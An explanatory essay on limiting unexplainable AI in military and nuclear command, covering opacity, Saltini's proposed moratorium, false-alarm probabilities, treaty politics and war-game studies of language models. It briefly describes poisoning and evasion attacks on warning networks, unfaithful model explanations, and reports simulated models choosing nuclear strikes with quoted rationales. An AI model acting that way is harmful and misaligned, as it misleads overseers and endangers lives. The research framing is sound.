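# Restricting the military use of AI that cannot be explained, and what explainable-AI research could change

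## What it means for a military algorithm to be unexplainable

An algorithm is opaque, or a "black box", when people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. The best-known examples are deep neural networks, which learn their behaviour from data and now do much of the world's image recognition, language processing and signal analysis. Armed forces want them for similar work. Some analysts, humanitarian organisations and governments want to keep them out of any military role in which one wrong output could start or widen a war, at least until somebody can explain them.

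A missile alarm can be built in two ways. In the older way, a programmer writes a rule, for example that the alarm sounds if the radar tracks an object moving faster than 1,500 metres per second at a height above 30 kilometres. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a technical report by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes existing air-defence weapons that work much like this, firing when an incoming object's speed and trajectory fall within set limits. In the newer way, engineers collect thousands of recorded radar returns, label each one "missile" or "not a missile", and use them to train a neural network, which develops its own way of telling them apart. Puscas's *AI and International Security*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), cites research from 2022 in which a network of this general kind improved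 the detection of targets in radar signals.

An officer on watch can use the rule to explain why an alarm sounded and predict what else would trigger it. The alarm sounded because the object was travelling at 1,900 metres per second at 45 kilometres. It would not have sounded at 25 kilometres. A neighbour's satellite launch next week will set it off, so the night shift needs to be warned. If the threshold is wrong, the officer can identify the number to change.

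The network gives the officer a score, perhaps "missile, 94%". The officer can run other tracks through it to see how they score, but no line in the program records which features of this track mattered, or why. The score itself is also hard to interpret. In the ICRC report, a similar figure from a self-driving car raises the questions of whether 94% is good enough, and how anyone could be sure of having reached 99.9% when the figure is only an estimate.

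### Why the weights explain nothing

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function f:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and b is one more learned number. A common choice of f turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. The outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next, and the last unit produces the score. No person picks the weights. They start out random, and in training a computer repeatedly runs labelled examples through the network, measures how far each score is from the right answer, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

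Suppose the radar network takes 200 measurements of each track and has two layers of 100 units before the final score. That makes 20,000 weights in the first layer, 10,000 in the second and 100 in the last, which is tiny by current standards. The network's opacity has little to do with secrecy. The officer could have every weight on paper, and a clerk could recompute the score by hand, but neither would learn why this track looked like a missile. A programmer chose the two numbers in the radar rule to stand for speed and height, but weight number 14,207 in the network stands for nothing in particular, because its effect on the score depends on the other 30,099 weights and on the track being scored.

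Programs other than neural networks can also be unexplainable. *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) distinguishes programs with too many interlocking functions for anyone to trace from programs whose learning leaves no reasoning to trace. A rulebook of a hundred thousand hand-written rules could belong to the first group. According to the ICRC report, however, some machine-learning methods store what they have learned in an organised structure that a user can examine, though this is difficult when the structure is large. Neural networks and unexplainable systems overlap heavily, but anyone drafting a restriction has to decide which of the two it should cover.

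### Four properties that the debate runs together

In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, Holland Michel (2020) describes the usual demand on military AI, which is that it should do what people expect and do so for reasons they can understand. Arguments about this demand rely mostly on four words.

A system is explainable to the extent that someone can give a true and usable account of why it produced an output. It is interpretable to the extent that a person can follow its workings directly, without a separate account. The radar rule is interpretable. The network is not, but it could still become explainable if another method produced accurate accounts of its outputs. A system is predictable to the extent that a person can foresee what it will do in given conditions, whether or not they know why. Its reliability is how consistently it does its job without failing.

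Official usage is looser. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI, finds that "transparency" is an umbrella term for all four in international debates. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) likewise treats predictability as part of transparency. *A Common Language for Responsible AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommended that the US Defense Department adopt the separate definitions of explainability and interpretability used by NIST, the American standards agency.

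The distinctions matter because real systems have some of these properties and lack others. The ICRC report gives the anti-personnel landmine as an example. A mine may go off every time something heavy enough steps on it, which makes it reliable, and its mechanism is easy to understand. Yet the soldier who lays it cannot know who will step on it, or when. In the ICRC's terms, the mine is predictable in the narrow sense (the process) but not in the broad sense (the outcome).

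Readable software can also go badly wrong. In 2003 the US Army's Patriot, an older, rule-based air-defence system, shot down a British Tornado and an American F-18, killing three people. An engineer could have read the system's rules afterwards, but that did not help the crews at the time. Puscas attributes the accidents to a combination of causes, including confusing displays and the ten seconds that operators had to veto the computer's solution.

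Systems that nobody can explain but that people can predict well enough are a harder case for supporters of a restriction. Wood argues that predictability is what matters for a simple autonomous weapon, because a soldier who knows when the weapon works and when it does not can use it responsibly without knowing why. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, extends this argument to opaque systems by comparing their operators to dog handlers, who learn what a dog will do through long training together, without knowing how its brain works. Holland Michel complicates this with the example of a drone that maps tunnels. However reliable the drone is, nobody can say in advance exactly what it will do, because nobody knows what is in the tunnels. Wood replies that the same is true of a soldier sent into the tunnels, and that the fair test is whether people can predict what the system will do given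 a particular input.

That seems the right test, but it is hard for a neural network to pass outside familiar conditions. Puscas describes how an algorithm trained on thousands of pictures may recognise ships well and then fail when the weather changes, a problem known as brittleness. Testers cannot try every input, and according to the ICRC report they cannot even know what share of the possible outputs they have covered. An enemy will look for the inputs they missed. Researchers have used a few small stickers to make the kind of image recognition used in self-driving cars read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign.

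### Explaining what, and to whom

A local explanation covers a single output, such as why the alarm sounded at 03:12, while a global explanation covers the whole model, including when the alarm sounds in general. One line of code in the radar rule provides both. For a neural network, explaining one output doesn't explain the whole model. A post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the fact, might be that the 03:12 alarm rested mostly on a jump in speed between two radar sweeps. Even if this is true, which is hard to check, it covers only one track, and the next alarm may rest on something else. Wood points out that a global explanation given before a mission, covering everything the system might meet, would either be too long to use or leave out cases that matter.

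People also want explanations for different purposes. Designers want to find and fix faults, and Wood thinks explanations are useful mainly for this and for later troubleshooting. Testers have to judge whether good results will carry over to operations. In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, asks whether passing tests can be enough when a system may be reaching right answers for wrong reasons. Puscas gives the plausible example of a ground vehicle whose navigation network repeatedly encounters trees next to warehouses and learns to rely on the association. The vehicle would do well on any test range where trees also stood next to the warehouses.

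The tester reports to a legal reviewer, who carries out the check that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires of its parties before they adopt a new weapon. The equipment then goes to commanders, who, as Boothby notes, may assume that it is lawful within its stated limits, so they first need to know those limits.

An operator with ten seconds, like the Patriot crews, has no time for a detailed explanation. Wood warns that a short one may omit the features the system tends to misidentify, leaving the operator without a sound basis for intervening. Wood also worries that detailed, informative explanations could give the impression that anyone with general training can operate the system. The investigator works after the event, with plenty of time and one output to explain. People can usually work out why a human erred and learn from it, but Boothby is concerned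 that they may not find out what went wrong in an AI process soon enough, or at all. A rule requiring only that the system be explainable does not specify which of these people the explanation must satisfy.

### The roles in which a wrong output could escalate

Puscas defines escalation as an expansion in the scope or intensity of interactions between states. It can be deliberate, accidental (through a misstep or the misuse of a weapon), or inadvertent (when a state intentionally does something it thinks is harmless but its rival sees as crossing a line). The risk from faulty algorithms is mostly of accidental or inadvertent escalation. A military role is escalation-sensitive if a wrong output could start, widen or intensify a conflict before people can correct it.

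Missile warning is the clearest case, because the output is itself a report that an attack has begun. Nuclear command, control and communications includes warning, along with the links, procedures and people a state relies on to order or withhold nuclear use. Puscas expects nuclear powers to be slow to put AI into command because it is too vulnerable and unpredictable, but thinks early warning is an appealing use for it.

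The last three items on the list are air and naval encounters during a crisis, cyber response, and advice on the use of force. In one of Puscas's scenarios, a surveillance drone's vision system fails over a cluttered border landscape, the drone strays into the neighbour's airspace, and the neighbour mistakes this for an attack. In cyber response, software that misidentifies the source of an intrusion could strike back at an uninvolved state before anyone could check. A decision-support system only analyses information or recommends actions, but a wrong assessment can still lead a commander to fire, and Puscas notes that people under high stress may trust AI systems more.

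Deciding which systems belong on this list takes judgement. When an AI sends supplies to the wrong place, there is usually time to correct the mistake, but Puscas also imagines maintenance software whose failure leads to deaths during a bombing exercise. A system's purpose does not determine whether it belongs either. Wood regards opaque AI pilots in dogfights as unobjectionable, partly because air combat between fighters offers few chances to hit the wrong target. That is a fair point about civilians in a war already under way, but it is much weaker for the same aircraft patrolling a disputed strait in peacetime, where the danger is that it fires at all.

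### Three ways to write a restriction

A government can ban a type of algorithm, such as deep neural networks. Engineers with access to the code could tell whether a system complied. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, count clarity among the conditions under which past arms control succeeded, and a ban on deep neural networks would be much clearer than a ban on "AI", which they consider hopelessly vague. But it would fit poorly with the worry behind it, because it would prohibit a network whose behavior its users could predict very well and allow an unreadable mass of hand-written rules.

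A ban on any system that fails an explainability test fits better. *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability*, by Article 36, an advocacy group named after the treaty article on weapons reviews, argues that a legal requirement of this sort would prohibit some ways for a weapon system to function and give reviewers a basis for scrutiny. Research could also change what is banned, since a model that failed the test one year might pass it the next. But the rule needs a test, and UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines*, the announcement of Holland Michel's study, conceded that nobody had made clear how to measure or enforce a threshold for understandability. Boothby suggests that thresholds should vary with the task, and that a decision to use nuclear weapons might require ten out of ten.

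The remaining option is to limit the ban to certain roles. The ICRC (2022) proposes comparable limits on autonomous weapons, restricting the types of target, the duration and area of operation, and the situations of use. A US declaration of February 2023, which Puscas quotes, applies to nuclear weapons and asks states to keep humans in control of, and involved in, every action critical to a decision on nuclear use. That wording does not require an explanation, and a state might claim to meet it with an opaque warning system and an officer who reads its output. Partial bans also have a mixed record. Lamberth and Scharre find that complete bans have generally held up better in wartime than rules that permit a weapon in some cases and forbid it in others.

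These forms of restriction can combine, as in a ban on neural networks in nuclear command alone. All of them are hard to verify, because states cannot easily see one another's software and a state could change its own after inspectors leave. Lamberth and Scharre propose regulating behaviour that others can observe, such as how uncrewed ships act near other vessels, but they accept that the role of AI in nuclear command would probably remain hidden. Verification is less of a problem for a state that restricts its own forces because it fears its own mistakes.

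The case for restricting unexplainable military AI starts from familiar complaints. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns of weapons that misclassify targets in unfamiliar conditions, escalate conflicts through unpredictable outputs and obscure who is accountable. The argument is that one wrong output in an escalation-sensitive role can do irreversible damage, and testing cannot rule that output out because real crises are rare, differ from the test data and involve opponents trying to deceive the sensors. Someone who knew why a model produced its outputs could judge whether its good record would hold in such a crisis, but nobody can judge this for an opaque model. On this view, states should use something else in these roles until they can make that judgment, even if the alternative performs less well.

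## The proposed moratorium on neural networks in nuclear command

The argument is most persuasive for nuclear weapons. In 2023 the analyst Alice Saltini, writing for the European Leadership Network, a London think tank on security policy, used it to call for a moratorium on neural networks in critical nuclear command, control and communications systems. Ideally all nine nuclear-armed states would join: China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. They could keep the rule-based programs that, according to Saltini, already run in these systems.

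Saltini does not list the systems that count as critical, but early warning must be one of them. Rautenbach (2022), in *Machine Learning and Nuclear Command*, explains that in the American system, infrared satellites and ground radars detect possible missiles, and analysts at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) have a few minutes to confirm the alert and inform the leadership. A neural network could take over part of the analysts' work. Rautenbach also discusses networks that would forecast an attack before any launch, using troop movements, supply lines and other intelligence. The Soviet Union tried something similar in the early 1980s, when some 300 operatives tracked 292 indicators that were fed into a primitive computer to assess whether to strike first. A moratorium would presumably cover forecasting too, along with any language model used to advise leaders in a crisis.

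It is less clear how far the moratorium should extend. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that the US Defense Department intends to integrate nuclear command into its Joint All-Domain Command and Control strategy, which relies on AI to organise and analyse information from across the armed forces. A neural network on the conventional side of that system could influence what nuclear commanders see without being part of nuclear command. A moratorium that did not cover such networks would be easy to comply with but might achieve little.

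Saltini chose the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) as the forum. The five nuclear-weapon states it recognises (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) would start talks at the preparatory meetings for the treaty's 2026 Review Conference, with outside experts attending. They could build on a paragraph in the 2022 draft final document that committed them to regular dialogue about emerging technologies. That paragraph had drawn no objections. The treaty's meetings could begin a moratorium but not complete it, because it would also need the other four nuclear-armed states. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

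### The technical grounds

The first of Saltini's four reasons for the moratorium is opacity. Saltini concludes that nuclear commanders would have no way to verify a neural network's predictions, because nobody can follow how it reaches them. That goes too far. Radar can confirm or contradict a satellite warning whether or not anyone can explain the warning, though commanders would still have no way to check the model's reasoning.

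The next concern is hallucination. The word usually refers to language models making up facts, but Saltini applies it to any confident output that the training data do not support, such as an image model labeling a dog as a cat. A warning network might mistake an unfamiliar atmospheric effect for incoming missiles, or incoming missiles for a meteor.

An adversary could cause the same errors deliberately through a cyber attack. It could alter the training data so that the model learns a false pattern (data poisoning), or use knowledge of the finished model's weaknesses to feed it signals that it would misread (evasion). In a January 2026 commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, Mennesson and Harjani add that a poisoned system might ignore particular threats, and that nobody might notice until a crisis. An undetected attack is a different danger from a false alarm,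 but a state that suspected its warning system could no longer detect attacks might also become quicker to launch its weapons.

The last argument for the moratorium is that real data is scarce. No country has recorded a large nuclear missile attack, so engineers would have to train a warning network largely on synthetic (simulated) data. If the simulation leaves something out, the network never learns about it. Test launches supply some real recordings, but states carry them out in peacetime, usually one missile at a time and often with notice.

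Explanation would directly solve only the problem of opacity. A good account of what a network had learned might also help expose a poisoned pattern or a quirk of the simulator. But it would not supply the missing data, and even a well-understood network could misread an unusual cloud. The popular summary of the proposal, that neural networks should be kept out of nuclear command until someone can explain them, therefore covers only about a quarter of Saltini's case.

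### When the moratorium would end

Saltini's text contains more than one answer to this, and the answers would produce quite different rules.

As described near the beginning of the paper, the moratorium would last until the technology is "fully explainable" and its technical limitations have been solved. If "fully" means that someone can account for every output, this would in practice be an indefinite ban. No large neural network comes close to that standard, and one that met it would also have to stop hallucinating.

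The proposal later calls for the nine states to keep the moratorium until they have explored and mitigated the risks and put formal regulations in place. Under this version, even if researchers succeeded completely, the ban could remain while diplomats negotiated the regulations.

The closing paragraph sets a lower bar for ending the moratorium. It ends once states have a robust set of criteria for deployment, or once the models' interpretability and reliability have improved substantially. Either condition is enough, so states could adopt criteria that require no explanation, such as a maximum error rate and confirmation by a second sensor. A government that wanted to leave could also cite a few years of progress in interpretability research and call it substantial, since nobody has defined the word.

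Of the approaches a treaty could take, agreed criteria for explainability look the most workable because they would give engineers a target. They would also postpone the hardest question, which is how much explanation to require and of what kind.

### From an unexplained alarm to a launch

Saltini illustrates the danger with a story set in 2029. The United States and China are at war over Taiwan, and for four years American forces have relied on a warning network that was trained on synthetic data and has never missed a test launch. The network reports a barrage of Chinese submarine-launched missiles. There is no time for further checks, the operator trusts the network's record, and the United States decides to launch a counterattack. The Chinese missiles turn out never to have existed. Some later blame an unusual mix of a routine submarine drill and odd atmospheric conditions, but nobody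 can establish the cause.

The sequence begins years before the alarm, when engineers train the network on data that happen to leave out this combination of drill and weather. An explanation could help most at this stage. If engineers discovered that the network relied on, say, disturbances at the sea surface, they could test it against submarine drills and retrain it. They would need to explain the whole model, which is much harder than explaining one output, but they would have months to work on it.

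Then the unusual conditions occur and the network produces a high score. No explanation can prevent this, because the score can't be explained until it appears.

The operator now has a few minutes. If a true and simple explanation arrived immediately, and pointed to surface disturbance where a drill was under way, the operator would have a reason to doubt the alarm. A plausible but false explanation could be worse than none, because it would give the operator a bad reason for confidence.

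At the next stage, a president wants to know whether missiles are on the way, and an account of the network's inner workings helps only if somebody can translate it into an answer. Much of the pressure on political leaders comes from whether they believe their own missiles would survive an attack, which explaining the alarm does not change. Leaders who expect to lose their missiles on the ground have a motive to fire on warning alone, while those who believe the missiles would survive can wait for the first impact.

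Nobody can recall ballistic missiles after launch, so an explanation at that point could only help the survivors of a limited nuclear exchange avoid another one.

### How much an explanation would be worth

A calculation with invented figures helps show how much the operator would gain. Suppose a warning system checks the sky once an hour, and the chance of a real attack in any given hour is 1 in 100 million. The system detects 99% of real attacks. When there is no attack, it raises a false alarm once in 100,000 checks, or about once every 11 years.

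Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alarm is real:

P(attack | alarm) = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the chance of an attack, d the chance of detecting it and f the chance of a false alarm when there is no attack. With the figures above, the result is about 0.001, so only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. This is because attacks are far rarer than false alarms, even though the system is right 99,999 times out of 100,000 when there is no attack.

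Suppose the operator now has a method of explanation that is good by ordinary standards. It exposes 95% of false alarms as false and wrongly discredits 5% of real ones. An independent sensor, such as a radar watching the same region, instead confirms 99% of real attacks and mistakenly confirms only 0.1% of false alarms. The table compares the two on 100,000 false alarms and the 99 real ones that would accompany them.

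| Further check | False alarms still standing | Real alarms still standing | Share of these that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 99 | about 0.1% |
| Explanation | 5,000 | 94 | about 2% |
| Independent sensor | 100 | 98 | about 50% |
| Both | 5 | 93 | about 95% |

With the explanation alone, an alarm is still 98% likely to be false. To match the sensor, the explanation would have to expose more than 99.9% of false alarms. It is far more useful in addition to the sensor, where it raises the probability that an alarm is real from 50% to close to certainty, provided that their errors do not coincide.

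Neural networks could undermine that condition. Suppose one network reads the satellite data, another reads the radar data, and engineers trained both on the same flawed simulation. The second might then repeat 10% of the first one's false alarms instead of 0.1%, and the share of confirmed alarms that are real would drop from about 50% to about 1%. A state could lose most of the value of its second sensor without noticing any change in the equipment.

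The numbers also depend heavily on the political situation. In a severe crisis, the chance of an attack in a given hour might be 1 in 10,000, and an alarm from the same system would then be about 91% likely to be real. But crises also bring drills, dispersing submarines and jamming, which may be missing from a network's training data. If these raised the false-alarm chance to 1 in 1,000, the probability that an alarm was real would fall to about 9%. The operator would see the same alarm in both cases and could not tell which probability applied.

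Testing cannot easily show that a warning network rarely raises false alarms. To be 95% confident that they occur no more than once in 100,000 hourly checks, testers would need about 300,000 checks in a row without one, or roughly 34 years of operation, mostly in peacetime. Engineers can run simulated checks much faster, but the result then depends on how realistic the simulation is. The best argument for explaining a warning network before it is installed is that an account of what the model relies on could be evidence of how it would behave in conditions no test has covered.

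### The false alarm of September 1983

The most famous nuclear false alarm came from a system that did not use a neural network. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's satellite warning system reported, with its highest level of confidence, that five American Minuteman missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a malfunction. Investigators later traced the fault to sunlight reflecting off high clouds, which the satellites had registered as the glow of missile engines.

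A moratorium on neural networks would not have prevented this false alarm. It came from older automated software whose actions people could trace, yet the system reported as high a confidence level as the one in Saltini's story. Petrov judged the alarm false without having an explanation for it, since he did not know about the sunlight that night. He doubted the system's accuracy, expected an American first strike to involve far more than five missiles, and had no confirmation of the launches from ground radar. He was using what the calculation treats as independent evidence.

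The explanation came afterwards, and it was useful then because engineers can correct a fault they understand. With an opaque network they might have had to guess, as the investigators do in Saltini's scenario. The incident also gives Saltini some support on another point. Petrov was sceptical partly because he had a low opinion of the equipment. Officers would be less sceptical of a network that had performed perfectly for four years, and one who did doubt it would find it harder to justify overruling it. This is only one case, and a different officer might have behaved differently, but it suggests that a second source of evidence and a willingness to doubt the machine matter more in the moment than knowing how the machine works.

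### Objections and replies

Critics can object that nobody could verify the moratorium. Software gives off nothing comparable to the seismic waves from a nuclear test or the neutrons from a warhead. Saltini's model is the 1992 American moratorium on nuclear testing, which by Saltini's account led to more use of computer simulation and helped bring about US support for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. But seismic stations in other countries can record a nuclear explosion. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25. The two missiles looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads.

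Inspectors could check compliance with a ban on neural networks without having to interpret them. Fujimoto and Benz doubt that interpretability methods can yet provide evidence that all experts would accept, but an inspector with access to the code could tell whether it contained layers of learned weights. The main difficulty is access, because an inspection that revealed how a state detects missiles would also reveal how to fool its detection system. Even an honest inspection might miss a workaround, such as a very large table of rules that engineers had copied from a trained network's behaviour.

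A state could also replace its software after inspectors leave, so Lamberth and Scharre consider devices that would monitor the software continuously and report any change, and chips that would fix the approved code in hardware. They also raise the possibility of software that proves how a program behaves without disclosing its contents. All of these need further development, and monitoring could be dangerous because the other side might mistake a routine update on the eve of a conflict for a violation. No nuclear power seems likely to accept such a device inside its command system soon.

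Supporters can reply that this kind of moratorium depends less on verification than most arms control does. If Russia secretly builds an extra missile, the United States is worse off, but it is probably safer if Russia secretly installs a network that really does produce fewer false alarms. A bad warning network most endangers the state that installs it and the country that state might attack by mistake, so each has a reason for restraint whatever the other does. The reply is weaker for networks that forecast attacks or speed up a first strike, where cheating could bring a real advantage. Lamberth and Scharre also cite a study of 48 wars between states which concluded that unilateral restraint is rare. But they find that arms control is easier when few countries have to agree and when armed forces do not yet depend on the technology, and both conditions may hold here for a while.

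Another objection is that a moratorium would give up valuable benefits. Saltini anticipates this and answers that pursuing an advantage could itself push states into deploying networks too early. That is a reasonable answer to generals who want to outpace a rival, but it does not address the possibility that neural networks would make nuclear war less likely. Human analysts get tired and bored, and Rautenbach cites research suggesting that machine learning could distinguish better between radar signals and so reduce false alarms. Newer weapons such as hypersonic missiles also give less warning and are harder to track. In the invented example, a network that cut false alarms tenfold would produce one every 114 years instead of every 11, so excluding it would mean keeping the more dangerous system. Rautenbach considers both complete exclusion and waiting for engineers to remove AI's technical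 flaws unsatisfactory, and prefers better training, changes to nuclear posture and confidence-building measures between states.

This objection depends on a tenfold improvement that would be hard to prove. Demonstrating it at the same level of confidence would take some 340 years of hourly checks, or a simulation that testers had good reason to trust. Supporters of a moratorium can therefore argue, without claiming that the network is worse, that nobody can yet know it is better and that the consequences of being wrong are too serious to find out by putting it into service.

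The last objection is that rule-based systems fail too. September 1983 was one of several false alarms. In November 1979 somebody fed a test scenario into American warning computers, which then displayed a Soviet attack, and in June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused another false warning. Rautenbach quotes an error rate of 0.1 to 0.5 mistakes per 1,000 lines of code even after rigorous testing, which would mean 100 to 500 mistakes in a million-line program. Saltini accepts that rule-based systems perform poorly in unpredictable situations. The usual reply is that people can find and repair the faults in such systems. This is true, but it does little to help someone who has to respond to the first false alarm a fault causes.

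These objections are stronger against a complete moratorium than against a narrower one. States could allow neural networks in warning systems provided that at least one channel, from sensor to screen, contained none, and that no alarm reached political leaders based on a network's output alone. This rule would be just as hard to verify as a complete moratorium, but it would preserve the independent evidence that most affects the calculation and still let states test a better detector alongside the old one.

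### What states have agreed instead

No nuclear-armed state has publicly adopted Saltini's moratorium. Governments have discussed human control over nuclear use, which is a different kind of rule.

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". A UN General Assembly resolution of 1 December 2025, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, took note of that statement and of a broader British and French commitment to human control of, and involvement in, all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions. The American and Chinese statement covers only the decision itself, while the British and French commitment also seems to cover early warning, since that informs the decision.

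The resolution demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. It also urges the nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that such systems will not initiate decisions on nuclear use autonomously. Its preamble shares several of Saltini's worries, among them hallucinations, intrusion and flawed training data. It does not mention opacity, and nothing in it requires an explanation or excludes any type of algorithm. (Explainability has come up more directly in the UN talks on conventional autonomous weapons.)

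The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations recorded in *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* that six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against it. The other three (China, India and Pakistan) abstained. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reported a similar committee vote of 115 to 8 a few weeks earlier.

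Britain, France and the United States had already endorsed human control in their own words, so the vote was not a rejection of it. According to RSIS, the three complained that the text ignored the potential benefits of AI for nuclear command, while Russia thought the nuclear-weapon states should discuss the subject among themselves before the Assembly took it up. But governments that would not support a non-binding text because it left out the benefits of AI are unlikely to accept a moratorium that requires them to give up neural networks altogether.

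Saltini had placed some hope in the 2026 NPT Review Conference, but it produced nothing on AI in nuclear command. The drafters dropped all language on the subject after Russia alone had opposed it in earlier versions (InDepthNews, 2026). The conference then ended without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so (United Nations, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*). Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) describes an impasse over a sentence about Iran, which the United States insisted on keeping and Iran refused to accept. AI was not the main reason the conference failed to reach agreement.

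At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). A line between the two capitals could do more to stop a false alarm than an AI system's explanation, if an officer could use it within minutes to ask whether anyone had fired, but neither report describes that kind of line.

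The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He did not mention nuclear weapons. The Chinese account was even more general. According to the state news agency Xinhua, Xi called for the two countries to ensure that AI remains under human control (Rediff, 2026, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*). Neither side has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

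Other governments have repeated the principle. India told the UN in October 2026 that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). At a conference on 4 December, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on the nuclear powers to ensure human control. All nine of those powers boycotted the conference, the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations* (2026).

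A system can satisfy a rule about algorithms but break a rule about human control, or the reverse. Suppose a fully automatic launcher fires when seismic sensors detect nuclear explosions and the leadership stops answering. (The Soviet Perimetr system worked on similar signals but left the launch to an officer in a bunker.) An engineer could write it in a few dozen readable lines without a neural network, so Saltini's moratorium would permit it, while a human-control rule would forbid it. The moratorium would forbid the warning network in Saltini's story. The 2024 statement and, at least on paper, the 2025 resolution would allow that network because humans assess the alarm and order the launch.

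States find human control easier to accept partly because it requires little of them. They can use any software as long as a person makes the decision, and RSIS observes that nobody has yet settled how to define human control or what counts as oversight. If the person has only a few minutes and a score of 94% to go on, control may amount to approving whatever the network reports. A stricter rule would specify what the person must have before deciding, such as confirmation from a separate sensor, a usable explanation or the authority to wait.

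## Language models in crisis simulations and command staffs

A language model seems to meet the demand for a usable explanation without further research. It is a neural network trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word, and it writes its answers a word or part of a word at a time. The radar network gave the officer on watch only a score of 94%, but a language model with the same data could add three paragraphs on speed, trajectory and the enemy's likely intentions.

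Those paragraphs come from the same opaque process as the answer. Suppose a commander asks a model whether a convoy is hostile and mentions that it probably is. The model agrees, citing the convoy's speed and route. Both points may be true, and an officer can check them. But if the model would have answered "civilian" without the commander's remark, the remark determined the answer and the explanation left it out. Researchers call such an explanation unfaithful because it does not report what drove the output. A rule that only required reasons would exclude the radar network that gives none and allow this model, even though this model gives its users more grounds for misplaced confidence.

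### The first war games

Researchers have little evidence of how language models behave in real crises, so they test the models in simulations. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of the same model each govern a fictional country for 14 simulated days. Each day, every copy wrote a short private assessment and then chose from 27 actions, ranging from diplomatic visits to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, running each ten times in each of three scenarios (an invasion, a cyberattack and a neutral start). They scored each action for severity, from −2 for de-escalation to 28 for non-nuclear violence and 60 for nuclear use.

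No model de-escalated to a statistically significant degree over the two weeks in any scenario. In the neutral scenario, where no one had attacked, the average daily escalation score of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rose from about 10 to 26. Some runs jumped by more than 50% in a single turn, and the researchers found no reliable pattern that predicted these jumps. GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 never took a nuclear action. In the neutral scenario, nuclear actions made up about 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions and about 7% of those taken by GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm.

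GPT-3.5's written reason for one full nuclear attack was that it would neutralise a rival's new arsenal and establish regional dominance. GPT-4-Base's written reason for another was "We have it! Let's use it." Anyone who read these before the launch would have had good grounds to stop it. Written reasons can therefore expose bad advice even when nobody knows whether they are faithful. But nobody in the experiment read them before the models acted. The same model also played every country, and some of the countries had conflicting goals from the start. Rivera and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept, and it cannot show how often a model advising a real government would recommend force.

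Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, compared language models with people by running both through a fictional crisis between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait. The human players were 214 national-security experts in 48 teams. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams in the same game, with 80 games for each configuration. Teams first recommended rules for using a new AI weapon, then recommended a response after it misfired and caused Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. Some of the differences favoured restraint, as the models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon select targets automatically.

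Before choosing, the model usually wrote out a discussion among the team members. They hardly disagreed, which the researchers call "farcical harmony". Describing every member as a strict pacifist, or every member as an aggressive sociopath, made no statistically significant difference to the actions. A transcript of six pacifists endorsing a plan would therefore reveal little about why the model chose it. The text did have some effect, because simulating a discussion led to more aggressive choices than asking for a decision directly. These results come from a single scenario and models that are now old. The models were also imitating a team of advisers, which is a different task from advising a team.

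### Newer models in nuclear crises

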